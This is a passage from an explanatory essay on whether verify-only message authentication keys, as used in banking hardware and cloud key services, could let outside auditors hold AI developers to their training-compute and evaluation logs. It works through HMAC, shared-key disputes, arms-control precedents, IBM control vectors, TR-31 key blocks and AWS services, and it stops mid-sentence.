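# Verify-only MAC keys for AI training and evaluation logs: can they give outside auditors non-repudiation?

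## What is a message authentication code, and what would an auditor need from it?

A message authentication code (MAC) is a method for checking that a record has not changed. It takes the record and a secret key and produces a short value called a tag. Anyone else who holds the key can recompute the tag later and check whether it matches. American bankers had a published standard for authenticating messages by 1981, and MACs now protect much ordinary internet traffic. Whether auditors could also use them to hold AI developers to their own records is a newer question.

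Suppose a company trains a large AI model from January to March. In September, a regulator sends an auditor to ask how much computing the training took and how the finished model did on its safety tests. The company has logs of both, but it wrote those logs itself and has had more than five months to edit them. The auditor wants some assurance that the logs have not changed since the company's systems recorded them.

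### What the records contain

Developers rarely publish their internal logs, but their public announcements give a fair idea of what the logs contain. Meta reported that it was training the largest of its Llama 4 models on about 32,000 graphics processors. It also gave the numerical precision, the rate of useful arithmetic per processor and the size of the training data, which was more than 30 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read). *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a compilation of public reports on the same models, covers the later stages too: a middle phase to extend how much text a model can take in at once, then fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs.

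An internal record of such work would add dates and hours per chip. It would also point to the model's checkpoints, which are saved copies of its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). An evaluation record would list the test, the exact version of the model, the scores, and the settings, such as how many attempts the model had at each question and which tools it could use.

One imaginary training run will serve as an example throughout. A developer runs 50,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of the arithmetic in training, for 90 days from 1 January to 31 March. Its software writes one record a day. Each chip performs an effective 4×10^14 operations per second, where "effective" means useful arithmetic and not the much higher peak rate that the manufacturer advertises. The figure is realistic. Meta reported 390 trillion operations per second per processor, or 3.9×10^14,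 and *Llama 3.1*, a page of notes on a 2024 talk about Meta's infrastructure, lists between 380 and 430 trillion for an earlier model on 8,192 to 16,384 processors. The total for the run works out as follows:

- 50,000 accelerators × 4×10^14 operations per second = 2×10^19 operations per second
- 90 days × 86,400 seconds per day = 7,776,000 seconds
- 2×10^19 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.56×10^26 operations

Each day adds 1.728×10^24 operations. The record for day 41 (10 February) might therefore list 50,000 accelerators, 24 hours, 1.728×10^24 operations for the day and a running total of about 7.08×10^25.

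The total matters because two American states have set a legal threshold of 10^26 operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses the same threshold. (The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a notice from the law firm Wiley.) Developers of models above the threshold have duties to publish and report. Under both laws, the total also includes any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so 1.56×10^26 is a minimum for this model.

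The example developer crosses the threshold on day 58, with a month of training left. It could appear to stay below the threshold by deleting 33 of the 90 records, or by changing 50,000 to 32,000 in every record.

### Hashes, tags and keys

The basic tool for catching such edits is a hash function, which turns a string of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, returns 256 bits whether the input is a single line or a year of logs. Changing one digit of the input gives a very different output, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 output, so a hash can serve as a record's fingerprint. A hash alone does little for an auditor who arrives after an edit, because the function is public and whoever edits the day 41 record can also hash the edited version and replace the old fingerprint. The auditor would notice only if they had obtained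 the old fingerprint before it was replaced.

A MAC brings in a secret. It consists of three algorithms:

1. Key generation picks a secret key K at random.
2. Tag creation takes K and a record M and returns a tag T.
3. Verification takes K, M and T and returns either "accept" or "reject".

There are several ways to build these. Krawczyk, Bellare and Canetti (1997), in *HMAC*, specified one that works with any hash function of the usual block-by-block design, and it became a US federal standard. Sönmez Turan and Brandão (2024), in *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)*, a draft that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) intends as the replacement for that standard, write the tag as:

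HMAC(K, M) = H((K₀ ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K₀ ⊕ ipad) ‖ M))

Here H is the hash function, ‖ joins two strings end to end, and ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit, giving 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. K₀ is the key, padded with zeros to the length of one input block of the hash function (512 bits for SHA-256). ipad is the byte 0x36 repeated to fill one block, and opad is the byte 0x5C repeated to the same length.

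The formula has two passes. The software first combines the key with the inner pattern, appends the record and hashes the whole string. It then combines the key with the outer pattern, appends the first hash and hashes again to produce the tag. To verify a record, a key holder repeats the calculation on it and accepts it if the result equals the stored tag.

The outer pass prevents an attack that works when the key followed by the record is hashed only once. With SHA-256 and many similar functions, someone who sees the output of that single hash can add text to the end of the record and compute the correct output for the longer version without learning the key. An intruder could use this to append lines to any day's log entry. Each SHA-256 tag takes 32 bytes, so the tags for all 90 daily records fit in less than three kilobytes.

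### What "unforgeable" means

Cryptographers require a good MAC to be unforgeable under chosen-message attack. In this test, an attacker who does not know the key can submit as many records as they like, with any content, to someone who does, and gets a correct tag back for each. The attacker wins by producing a valid tag for any record they did not submit, even a meaningless one. The MAC is unforgeable if no feasible amount of computation gives the attacker more than a negligible chance of winning. The test is deliberately harsher than a real attack, in which an intruder would want a tag for one particular false record and would probably have seen only a handful of genuine tags.

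HMAC tags are hard to forge. Sönmez Turan and Brandão put the strength of HMAC with SHA-256 at 128 bits, so a forger would need about 2^128 computations. This relies on the standard assumption that the core of the hash function behaves like a random function when part of its input is secret. Shorter tags are easier to forge. With 64-bit tags, a forger who is allowed 2^24 guesses (about 17 million) has one chance in 2^40, or roughly one in a trillion, of finding a valid one. A developer that tags one record a day has no reason to shorten its tags.

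Sönmez Turan and Brandão define a forgery as something made by an adversary who does not know the secret key. That condition is the important part for an auditor, because the developer in the example does know the key. HMAC would protect the training log against a hacker or an employee who can access the files but not the key. It would not protect the log against the company itself, which can rewrite the day 41 record and compute a valid tag for the new version.

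The delay between writing a tag and checking it causes a second difficulty. When an auditor checks a tag dated February in September, anyone who has stolen the key in between could have written both the record and its tag the week before. Krawczyk and colleagues argued that breaking a MAC does less lasting harm than breaking encryption, because a break has "no adversarial effect on information authenticated in the past". That is true when the receiver checks each message on arrival, as internet software does, but not when an auditor checks it months later.

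### Signatures and hardware security modules

Digital signatures use two keys, while a MAC uses one. The signer computes a signature from the record with a private key that only the signer holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but that key does not help them make new signatures. A signature can therefore persuade people who had no part in the original exchange. Sönmez Turan and Brandão describe the assurance from a MAC as "not transferable to third parties", because anyone who holds the key could have made the tag.

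Hardware may offer a way around that limit. A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device, often a plug-in card or a sealed box, that stores keys and performs cryptographic operations internally, so the keys never appear in readable form on an ordinary computer. Some models erase their keys when they detect tampering. Whoever sets up the device can also give a key a key-usage restriction, which limits the operations the device will perform with it.

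Suppose the developer holds a copy of a MAC key that it may use to create tags, called the generating key. The auditor holds the same key inside an HSM that allows only verification, which makes the auditor's copy a verify-only key. The two copies are identical, so either would be enough to create a tag, but the auditor cannot create one without defeating the HSM. Some financial systems divide their keys this way. The arrangement is appealing for AI oversight because if the auditor's copy cannot make tags, then a valid tag on the day 41 record ought to have come from the developer.

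### Four properties to keep apart

How useful that would be depends on what the auditor is trying to establish. "Authenticated" can mean several things, and the day 41 record shows how a record can be authenticated in one sense but not another.

Integrity means that the record is unchanged, so it reads in September exactly as it did on 10 February. Origin means who made the record. A MAC can show that it came from someone with the key, which identifies the developer only if nobody else could have used a copy of the key to create tags. An auditor can be satisfied of both integrity and origin and still be unable to prove either to anyone else.

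Non-repudiation goes a step further, to convincing a third party. IEEE's explainer *Non-repudiation* requires evidence that a third party can verify even if they were absent at the time and trust neither side. One example is a judge hearing a dispute between a developer and a regulator. The developer says that the regulator altered the record, the regulator denies it, and the judge has to decide from the evidence presented.

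Official definitions of *non-repudiation* differ over whether a MAC could ever provide it. NIST's glossary lists a dozen or so. One, from the federal standard for digital signatures, refers to data that came from "a specific entity in possession of the private key". Only a signature can meet that definition, since a MAC has no private key in this sense. Another requires only protection against an individual who falsely denies an action, and does not mention any technology. The second is more useful for judging verify-only keys, because the first excludes MACs by definition.

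Lawyers use "non-repudiation" differently again. The Society of American Archivists' *nonrepudiation* entry quotes a 2000 article by McCullagh and Caelli, who point out that in law a person can always dispute a signature attributed to them, either as a forgery or as a genuine signature obtained by fraud or undue influence. No cryptographic method takes that right away. Non-repudiation is therefore best read as evidence strong enough that the author cannot credibly deny the record to a third party. The strength of that evidence is a matter of degree and depends on how well people guarded the keys as well as on the mathematics.

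The last property is truth, meaning that the record describes what happened. The day 41 record is true if 50,000 accelerators ran for 24 hours at the stated rate. Neither a MAC nor a signature can establish this, because both are computed from whatever text is supplied. The monitoring software may have miscounted the chips, or the developer may have planned ahead, written 32,000 in the record on 10 February and tagged it within the second. The auditor would then have an unaltered record from the developer with the wrong number in it, even if the evidence of origin were good enough to prevent the developer from denying having written it.

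## Why does a secret shared among developers not show who wrote a record?

Sharing one key would be the simplest way for a group of AI developers to protect their logs with MACs, but a valid tag would not show which of them wrote a record. An industry body could generate the key and give a copy to every member and to the auditor, so that all of them could check each other's records. The same key is used to make tags and to check them, so anyone who held a copy could have produced a valid tag.

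### Why anyone who can check can also forge

The argument takes four short steps:

1. To check tag T on record M, a key holder computes HMAC(K, M) and compares the result with T.
2. The same calculation created T in the first place, and it works on any record, true or false.
3. Anyone who can check a tag this way can therefore create a valid tag for any record they like.
4. So a valid tag shows only that someone with K computed it.

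Even rejecting a forgery involves computing a valid tag for it. Suppose someone gives the auditor a false version of the day 41 record that lists 32,000 accelerators but carries the tag from the 50,000 version. The auditor's software computes the correct tag for the false version, compares it with the attached one, and rejects the record because the two differ. The software has then briefly held the tag a forger would need to make the false version pass. Properly written software discards that tag, but the mathematics doesn't prevent a program from keeping it.

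The mathematician Gustavus Simmons wrote in the 1980s, in *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes*, that parties who share a secret "can each do anything the other can do". The sender can therefore disown a message it sent, and the receiver can invent a message and attribute it to the sender. The victim in either case knows what happened but cannot prove it to anyone else.

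The argument assumes that the checker can use the key freely, which is what a verify-only key is meant to prevent.

### Four developers, one auditor, one key

Suppose four developers, A, B, C and D, share a key with one auditor. Developer A is the company with the 90-day training run. In September the auditor finds a record for day 41 in the group's archive. The record lists 50,000 accelerators and has a valid tag. Developer A says the record is fake and produces another version, which lists 32,000 accelerators and also has a valid tag.

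Five parties could have made either version. Developer A may be lying about its own record, or a competitor may have planted the higher figure to put A's run over the 10^26 threshold, which 50,000 accelerators would do and 32,000 would not. The auditor could have written it too. Both tags are correct, so HMAC cannot be used to choose between the versions.

Each honest party knows that it did not write the record and can rule itself out. This leaves an honest auditor with four suspects, and an honest developer A with a different four. A judge has no such knowledge and must consider all five. To check the tags, the judge would need a copy of the key, and would then become a sixth possible author of any later record.

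Putting the author's name in the record does not show who wrote it. Developer B can name "Developer A" as the author and use the shared secret to compute a valid tag for the record, just as A can.

*Multicast Security*, by Canetti, Garay and colleagues, studies messages sent to many recipients at once, such as stock quotes and online conferences. It distinguishes two properties that an auditor might confuse. Group authenticity means that members can tell whether a message came from someone in the group, while source authenticity means that they can tell which member sent it. A key that everyone shares provides only group authenticity. In the example, the auditor could rule out a hacker who had no key, but could not prove that any particular developer wrote a record.

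### A separate key for each developer

The obvious fix is to give each developer its own key, which it shares only with the auditor. Four developers then need four keys, or ten if they also want to exchange authenticated records with each other, because each pair among the five parties needs its own key. Developer B can no longer write records in A's name because it does not have A's key.

If only developer A and the auditor hold A's key, only they can make a valid tag with it. The auditor knows that it did not tag the record, so the record came from A, unless someone stole the key. *JSON Web Signature (JWS)* (Jones, 2015), a standard for protecting data that web services exchange, notes that a MAC can identify the sender when only two parties know the key and the recipient knows that it did not create the message. But the auditor still cannot prove to a third party, such as a judge, that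 A wrote the record, because A can claim that the auditor used the shared key to make it up.

Arms-control engineers met the same problem more than fifty years ago. Sandia was designing seismic stations that the United States would place on Soviet territory to detect violations of a proposed nuclear test ban. The Americans needed to know that nobody had altered the data in transit, and the Soviets insisted on being able to read it so that the stations could send only what the treaty allowed. In 1972 Simmons and two colleagues found a compromise, an early form of MAC. The station sent its readings unencrypted with a short encrypted authenticator attached, and the Americans later gave the Soviets the key to check that the authenticator hid nothing.

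Simmons explains that this was good enough if the United States meant to act alone, for example by leaving the treaty, but not if it had to persuade the United Nations or NATO. The Soviets could dismiss an incriminating message as an American forgery, and the Americans could not disprove that because everyone knew they had the key.

In the seismic case the inspectors owned the recording equipment, whereas an AI developer writes its own logs. But the developer's excuse would be the same. A separate key for each developer may be enough for an auditor who is only deciding which logs to examine next, because that auditor only has to satisfy itself. A regulator who wants to impose a fine has to convince others, like the Americans at the United Nations.

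Sandia's later designs removed the inspectors' ability to forge data. One design combined several authentication systems, each controlled by a different party. According to *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, an undetectable forgery would have required all the parties to collude. By 1996 another Sandia report, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, was recommending public-key methods for treaties with many members.

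### Giving the two sides different knowledge

The dispute arises because the two sides know the same secret at the same time. Researchers have tried changing both parts of that.

In *Timed Efficient Stream Loss-Tolerant Authentication (TESLA)* (Perrig, Song and colleagues, 2005), the sender uses a new MAC key for each interval and publishes that key a few intervals later. Receivers accept a message only if it arrived before the sender could have published the key. Each key is the output of a one-way function applied to the next key, so receivers can check that a newly published key belongs to the series.

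Developer A could tag its day 41 record with a key for that day, send the record to the auditor on 10 February and publish the key on 13 February. The auditor would know that the record was genuine, because on 10 February only A could have made the tag. After the key was published, anyone could make the same tag, so a judge would need separate evidence that the auditor received the record before 13 February. Perrig and colleagues therefore state that TESLA does not provide non-repudiation. TESLA also would not help an auditor who first saw the logs in September.

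Simmons tried giving the sender and the receiver different secrets, with a trusted arbiter in the middle. *Authentication codes that permit arbitration* announced the first such codes in 1987. The smallest example reports one coin toss using eight possible messages:

1. The receiver secretly chooses four messages that it will accept, two for heads and two for tails, and tells the arbiter.
2. The arbiter picks one message from each pair and gives only those two to the sender.
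3. In a dispute, the arbiter certifies a message only if it is one of the two that the sender was given.

A receiver who wants to forge a "heads" message has to guess which of its two "heads" codewords the sender had, and will be wrong half the time. Larger codes can make the chance of a successful forgery as small as the parties like. Secret keys can therefore help settle a dispute between two hostile parties, as long as the parties have different powers. This requires an arbiter whom both sides trust and who takes part before anyone writes a record. These codes also use up a great deal of secret material, which would be awkward for a log that grows every day.

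### Deniability on purpose

*Off-the-Record Communication, or, Why Not To Use PGP* (Borisov, Goldberg and Brewer, 2004) presents a chat system meant to resemble a private conversation. PGP, a program for protecting email, lets people digitally sign messages. If Alice signs a message to Bob and someone later breaks into Bob's computer, the intruder gets proof of what Alice said. The chat system was designed to let Bob be sure that he was talking to Alice without being able to prove it to anyone else.

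The Off-the-Record Messaging protocol uses MACs because they don't let a recipient prove to anyone else who wrote a message, which also makes them awkward for auditors. Alice and Bob sign only the opening exchange, in which they set up a shared secret. After that, Alice uses the secret to attach a MAC to each message. Bob knows that he did not write the message, so Alice must have. If he shows it to someone else, Alice can say that he wrote it himself.

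Two further steps increase the number of people who could have written a message. First, the software derives each MAC key from the key that decrypts the message, so anyone who can read a message can also alter it and give it a new tag. Second, once Alice knows that Bob has received every message under a given MAC key, her software publishes that key. This does not harm Bob, because he has already checked those messages. From then on, anyone could have made the tags, so they can't show who wrote the messages.

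An auditor who arrives in September with a shared key is in much the same position as an outsider who finds an old chat transcript. The cryptography does not settle who wrote it, but the author's denial may still fail. *Multi-party Off-the-Record Messaging* (Goldberg, Ustaoğlu and colleagues, 2009) describes a case in which two people tell a judge that Alice made a statement that she denies making. If the accusers could have forged the transcript, the judge has to weigh the witnesses against each other. The judge may consider how many there are and what they stand to gain, and may give extra weight to testimony from a law enforcement officer.

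A regulator could therefore win a dispute over a record with a shared-key tag, but mostly because the judge found the regulator credible. Separate keys could strengthen the testimony. Suppose developer A shares a different key with each of two auditors and tags every record under both keys. Neither auditor can make the other's tag, so to forge a record with both tags, they would have to collude or one would have to steal the other's key. Many judges would find that hard to believe of two independent organisations, but the argument would still depend on their independence as well as the tags.

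### When one copy leaks

When a whole group shares one key, each holder depends on the security of all the others. If each of the five holders had a 1% chance of leaking its copy in a given year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one leak would be about 4.9%. A thief who stole developer D's copy could write records in the name of A, B or C. Because the five copies are identical, a forged tag would not show which one had leaked.

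The group would have to replace the key everywhere, and would also have to do so whenever a member left, as Canetti and colleagues point out for any group that wants to cut off a former member. Replacing the key protects only later records, because anyone who kept or stole the old one can still use it to backdate entries. Changing keys every month would limit the damage only if the holders stored the old keys separately, so that a thief could not take them all at once.

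A leak also helps anyone who wants to deny a genuine record. Once the key is public, any of the developers can blame an embarrassing entry on an unknown forger. A developer with something to hide might leak the key deliberately, much as Off-the-Record Messaging publishes used MAC keys so that people can deny what they wrote in a chat. Simmons worried about this tactic in the treaty case, and under the later Sandia design the host could not disown messages by giving away its own key.

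If each developer has a separate key, a leak of D's key puts only D's records in doubt. An auditor who checked those records before the leak can still trust its own copies, though it may struggle to convince anyone else that they are the originals.

### What a shared secret is still good for

A shared secret is enough when the key holders trust each other and worry only about outsiders. Simmons gives the example of military orders. The commander trusts the subordinate not to invent orders, and the subordinate trusts the commander not to disown real ones. They both just want to know that the enemy did not send the message.

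The same is true inside a single AI developer. If each of 50,000 accelerators reported its status once a second, the company would collect 4.32 billion readings a day. If the monitoring software and the archive shared a key, the company could detect changes made by an intruder, or by an employee who could edit the files but did not have the key. The company does not need to prove to itself which of its machines made a tag.

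Inspectors sometimes divide the work in a similar way. In *Methodology For Monitoring the Correctness Of the Transmission Of Data*, Mukhortova and Afonin studied how inspectors under the nuclear test ban could send readings from their tablets to a server. HMAC was faster than a common signature method in their benchmark. They suggest using HMAC for large volumes of routine data, with frequent key changes, and keeping digital signatures for critical evidence. The Red Box, an arms-control device described in *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data*, combines secret and public keys. It checks that readings came from authentic equipment before signing them and passing them to the host country for review.

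## How do banks give one party a key that can only verify?

Banks attach a usage rule to each copy of a key. A hardware security module (HSM) checks the rule before it performs any operation, and the copy becomes useless if someone edits the rule. Two institutions can therefore hold the same secret while only one of them can create tags with it.

In the 1980s, IBM developed one way to give a party a key that can only verify. Matyas, Abraham and colleagues set out the design in *Data cryptography operations using control vectors*, a patent IBM filed in 1989. IBM's manuals for bank hardware still list control vectors.

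### How a control vector works

In IBM's design, the HSM permanently holds one master key, KM. It encrypts the bank's other keys under KM, and ordinary computer storage holds the encrypted copies. Each copy comes with a control vector C, a non-secret 64-bit string that lists the key's permitted uses.

The HSM ties the two together by mixing the control vector into the encryption. To store a key K, it computes:

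stored key = E(KM ⊕ C, K)

Here E(X, K) means "encrypt K, using X as the encryption key", and ⊕ is the same bit-by-bit comparison as in the HMAC formula. (KM has 128 bits, so the HSM combines C with each half of it.) When a program wants to use K, four things happen:

1. The program sends the HSM the stored key, its control vector, the data and the name of an operation.
2. The HSM checks whether the control vector permits that operation, and refuses if it does not.
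3. The HSM computes KM ⊕ C and uses it to decrypt the stored key.
4. The HSM performs the operation and returns the result, but never K itself.

Suppose an auditor with a verify-only copy edits the control vector so that it also permits creating tags. The edited vector passes the check in step 2. But changing even one bit of the vector changes KM ⊕ C, so in step 3 the HSM decrypts the stored key to a meaningless number. The HSM will make a tag with that number, but the tag will not match any the developer would have made.

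The HSM must also hide the correct tag, which it computes to check the one supplied. The verify operation in the patent returns only "yes" or "no". The hardware could process only a limited amount of data per call, so long records took several calls. With a limit of 4,000 eight-byte blocks, for example, a record of 10,000 blocks would take three. Between calls, the HSM gives the program a running value to pass back in. With the type of MAC that the banks used, that value could reveal a valid tag, so the HSM encrypts it before handing it over. The hardware did not solve a related problem, which is that a user who could choose how many bytes of a tag to compare might be able to work out the whole tag.

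### One bit of difference

IBM's *DES control vector table* gives the actual values for MACs built on DES, an old cipher that banks used widely. A "MAC" key can create and verify tags, while a "MACVER" key can only verify them. For the shortest keys, the two control vectors are, in hexadecimal:

- MAC: 00 05 **4D** 00 03 00 00 00
- MACVER: 00 05 **44** 00 03 00 00 00

The second byte, 05, marks both as keys for authenticating data. Only the third byte differs. It covers bits 16 to 23, counting from zero, and IBM's rules for building control vectors explain the bits that matter here:

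| Bit | Meaning | MAC (4D = 01001101) | MACVER (44 = 01000100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | May leave this system | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | May create tags | 1 | 0 |
| 21 | May verify tags | 1 | 1 |
| 23 | Parity, which keeps the number of 1s even | 1 | 0 |

The whole difference between the two copies is therefore one permission and the parity bit that goes with it.

Both default vectors allow the holder to export the key to another system. The developer in the example would probably want to turn off export for the auditor's copy by setting bit 17 to 0, which would change the third byte from 44 to 05. In the patent, no instruction could turn export back on. IBM's later rules make one exception, for the Control Vector Translate service.

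The developer's HSM could generate K and make both copies at once. It would encrypt one copy for itself under its master key, with a control vector that permits creating tags. It would encrypt the other under a transport key shared with the auditor's HSM, with a control vector that permits only verification. The auditor's HSM would decrypt that copy internally and encrypt it again under its own master key, keeping the same control vector. No one at either company would need to see K.

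According to IBM's *MAC keys*, the permissions for HMAC keys, which the training log would use, are flags stored with the key, and they can restrict a copy to verification. MAC keys for AES, the cipher that replaced DES, can also be generate-only. The developer does not need a generate-only key, since letting it check its own tags does no harm.

### A signature system made from secret keys

The patent applies this split to a problem that it calls "message integrity with non-repudiation". Each user has a MAC key of their own, in two encrypted forms. In the example of the four developers, the procedure would be:

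1. Developer A keeps the generating form private and puts the verify-only form in a public directory, under its own name.
2. Developer A tags a record with the generating form and sends the record and tag to the auditor.
3. The auditor looks up A's verify-only form in the directory. If the directory is on a different machine, the two HSMs transfer the key under a transport key.
4. The auditor's HSM checks the tag and answers "yes" or "no".

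Developer B can look up the same entry and check A's records, but cannot create a tag in A's name. Matyas and colleagues concluded that A could not deny a record that passed the check. Elsewhere in the patent, they called this separation the "equivalent of electronic signature".

A fuller version adds the sender's and receiver's names and a sequence number. The receiver accepts a message only if its number is one higher than that of the last message from the same sender. An auditor who received the training log this way would notice a missing day.

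The directory resembles a directory of public keys, but its contents are more dangerous because A's entry contains A's secret in encrypted form. Checking a tag therefore requires an HSM that can decrypt the entry and enforces its control vector. If everyone trusted the hardware, a judge with such an HSM could check A's records without being able to forge them.

The inventors wrote that the method was no more secure than the hardware and "assumes a mutual trust" in the keys stored there. They designed it to resist an insider who had minutes or hours with the machine in its normal location and only limited electronic equipment. They expressly excluded laboratory attacks at a site the attacker controlled, but an auditor who owned the HSM could take it to a laboratory.

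### Sending the rule to another institution

Control vectors are IBM's own format, which causes trouble when a bank that uses IBM hardware exchanges keys with one that does not. According to IBM's *TR-31 symmetric key management*, the sender used to remove the rules and send only the encrypted key, and the receiver then attached new rules. An insider at the receiving bank could attach different rules, so a key the sender meant for verification could be used to create tags.

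X9, the American committee for financial industry standards, published a common format called TR-31 in 2005. It packs a key and its rules into a "key block", which begins with a readable header. If the developer sent the auditor a verify-only HMAC key this way, the main fields would be:

| Position in header | Field | Auditor's copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Method used to protect the block | D (based on AES) |
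| 5–6 | Purpose of the key | M7 (HMAC) |
| 7 | Algorithm | HMAC |
| 8 | Mode of use | Verify only |
| 11 | Exportability | Not exportable |

A block for a second machine at the developer could contain the same secret, with "generate" in position 8.

In the newer methods, the sending HSM protects the header with a MAC. It derives an encryption key and a MAC key from a key that the two institutions share for this purpose. It then computes the MAC over the header and the secret key together, and encrypts the secret key. The receiving HSM decrypts the secret key, recomputes the MAC and rejects the block if the two MACs differ, as they would if someone had changed "verify" to "generate" in the header on the way.

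This protection is itself a shared-secret MAC, so it has the weakness described in the previous section. Anyone who obtained the shared wrapping key in readable form could decrypt the block and build a new one with any rules they liked. The restriction on the auditor's copy therefore depends on the wrapping key staying secret.

The format also restricts a key's use only if the receiving device enforces it. In the 2022 slides *X9.143 and PCI PIN Compliant Key Blocks*, Richard Kisley, IBM's chief engineer for HSMs, warned that "nothing in TR-31 is enforceable" because it was only a technical report. A supplier could read and write the blocks correctly and still ignore the mode of use. Kisley advised customers to ask whether the device enforces the mode and the other fields. In 2021, X9 had turned the format into a formal standard, X9.143, with mandatory requirements that an auditor can check.

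For AI logs, the developer should be the one to ask Kisley's question, because if the auditor's HSM ignored the mode of use, the auditor could forge the developer's records. The developer would then have good reason to disown genuine records.

Banks have also been moving away from using XOR (⊕) to attach rules to keys. Because a control vector is public, someone who learned KM ⊕ C could XOR it with C to recover KM, which protects every other key on the system. Kisley pointed out the same flaw in TR-31's original method. The newer methods derive their keys with a one-way function, so an attacker who recovers a derived key cannot compute the shared key from it.

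PCI, the card industry's security standards body, forced the change by requiring companies that handle PINs to use TR-31 or X9.143 blocks, or a proprietary format that had passed an independent review, by January 2023. To comply, IBM introduced a new way of encrypting its own stored keys in May 2021 (IBM, 2021). The criteria Kisley listed require a device to enforce the attributes of PIN keys and to bind those attributes to the keys cryptographically, but they do not require MAC keys to be split between a party that generates and a party that verifies.

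### One-way keys in German banking

The German Banking Industry Committee (DK) has a scheme that does require the split. It specifies how two institutions can derive matching keys for use in one direction only. IBM's *Key type vectors* describes how IBM's hardware implements it.

The scheme calls the institutions A and B, and a 16-byte code describes the key they want. For a MAC key, the code specifies, from left to right, version 0 of the format, the key type (MAC), the AES cipher, a length of 256 bits and CMAC, a type of MAC that uses a cipher where HMAC uses a hash function. The last byte gives the direction. A value of 01 means A is active and B is passive, so A's HSM produces a generate-only key and B's produces a verify-only key. A value of 10 reverses the roles.

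The code is also an input to the calculation that creates the key, so editing the code produces a different key, much as editing a control vector does.

The format has a value for keys that work in both directions, but IBM marks it "defined but unsupported". Two banks that authenticate messages to each other need two MAC keys, one for each direction. A developer and an auditor would need only one, because only the developer writes the log. They would have to use CMAC, since IBM does not yet support HMAC in this scheme.

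### Separate copies, or one key in the cloud?

In IBM's patent and the German scheme, each party has a restricted copy of the key in its own hardware security module (HSM). Other systems store one key centrally and control which operations each party can perform with it.

In *Proposal to provide sufficient interoperable key roles for financial applications*, Geater, Arnold and Dunn (2009) proposed changes to KMIP, a protocol that lets different companies' products exchange keys with a central server. They worked for Thales, IBM and SafeNet, which all sold security hardware. Under their proposal, the server treats the key as a single object and, when a client requests it, sends it with permissions that depend on who the client is. The developer would receive the key with "MAC" permission and the auditor with "MAC Verify".

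This saves administrators from synchronizing several copies. But each client still receives the key, so its own device must enforce the permissions. Geater and colleagues stated that the system's security fails if the verifying end can use its key to generate MACs.

They also explained that a device needs separate permissions for generating and verifying MACs, because a MAC built on a cipher uses the cipher's "encrypt" operation for both. A device that checked only whether a key could encrypt could not distinguish between the two.

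A cloud service can go further and never give out the key. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers this in its general key-management service, where an HMAC key never leaves Amazon's HSMs unencrypted. Customers send in a record and call either GenerateMac or VerifyMac, and the key's access controls determine who may call each operation. The developer could have permission to call GenerateMac and the auditor to call VerifyMac.

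This would be easier to run than a pair of HSMs, but an administrator can edit an access policy at any time without changing the key, whereas a control vector is part of the key's encryption. The auditor could give itself permission to create tags if it administered the account, and the developer could use the same role to withdraw the auditor's permission to check them. The parties would probably need someone else to run the account. They would also need a reliable history of the policy, because a dispute over February's records would depend on who had been able to create tags since the start of February.

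Everyone would have to trust the cloud company too. That might be awkward if the same company rented the developer its chips.

The AWS service accepts messages of up to 4,096 bytes, so the developer would have to tag a hash of any longer training log record. AWS also recommends limiting how long a tag remains effective, to stop someone reusing an old one. That is sensible for a login token, but an auditor may need to check a log record's tag seven months or several years after its creation.

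Amazon's separate service for payment companies is closer to the banking model. AWS's *Valid keys for cryptographic operations* lists three permitted settings for an HMAC key: generate, verify, or both. AWS recommends against creating a key with only one of these permissions, because a customer who creates a generate-only key and has no other copy can't check the tags. But AWS allows customers to import or export a single-permission key when another system will perform the other operation, which is the arrangement a developer and an auditor would want.

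### How common is it?

There is strong evidence that banks can give one party a key that can only verify. The evidence that most banks do so is weaker, although people sometimes say the practice is common in the finance industry.

Geater and colleagues called this split "fairly common practice in established crypto systems" and used MACs as their example. They came from three competing suppliers, so they should have known what their customers did, although they gave no figures. IBM and AWS support the split, and X9's key blocks have a field for it. The German scheme is better evidence of actual use, because a national banking body specified it and IBM still maintains it. IBM's *CCA and PKCS #11 Algorithm Currency*, a set of update notes for its mainframe software, includes further changes for the German committee.

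The split does not seem to be automatic. IBM's ordinary DES "MAC" key can both create and verify tags, and the 1989 patent describes a plain version of message authentication in which both users have both permissions. The IBM update notes also describe a utility that generates a pair of keys, one for the local system and one for a remote system. If an administrator sets permissions with the utility's usage keyword, both copies get the same permissions, so a bank that wanted them to differ would have to set them another way.

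The split is therefore a well-established option in bank hardware, and at least one national scheme requires it. It is unclear how many banks use it for their MAC keys.

### Do banks use it to settle disputes?

The engineers who describe the practice mostly give a different reason for it, which is to limit what an insider or a thief can do with a key. IBM's explanation of TR-31 is about insiders who change a key's rules. Geater and colleagues wrote that financial key roles were meant to "prevent abuse of keys". Their list of permissions includes one for non-repudiation, but it is separate from the two for MACs, and they did not connect it to those two.

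A bank might want separate keys for generating and verifying codes even if it never expected a dispute. IBM's MAC keys can also generate and check the short security codes on Visa cards. A system that approves purchases needs to check those codes but does not need to create them. If the bank gives that system a MACVER key, someone who breaks into the system cannot use the key to generate codes for counterfeit cards. IBM also has separate key types for generating and verifying PINs.

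The 1989 patent by Matyas and colleagues is the exception because it presents the split as a way to stop users from denying that they sent a message. But the patent only describes a possible use, and there is little public evidence that banks have relied on verify-only keys to prove authorship in court.

Banks also have less need for that kind of proof. A contract between a bank and its customer can specify who bears the loss from an unauthorised transfer, and card networks have their own rules for disputed payments. Both can assign the loss even when nobody can prove who sent a message. An AI developer and a regulator could similarly agree, for example, that any record with a valid tag counts as the developer's unless the developer reported a stolen key before the dispute began.

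## What does a verify-only key prove, and to whom?

A contract can make the developer answerable for every record with a valid tag. Without one, a regulator has to argue from the tag to its author. Suppose the auditor's hardware security module (HSM) accepts the day 41 record, which lists 50,000 accelerators, and the developer denies having written it. The regulator can reply that the developer's own HSM must have made the tag, provided that:

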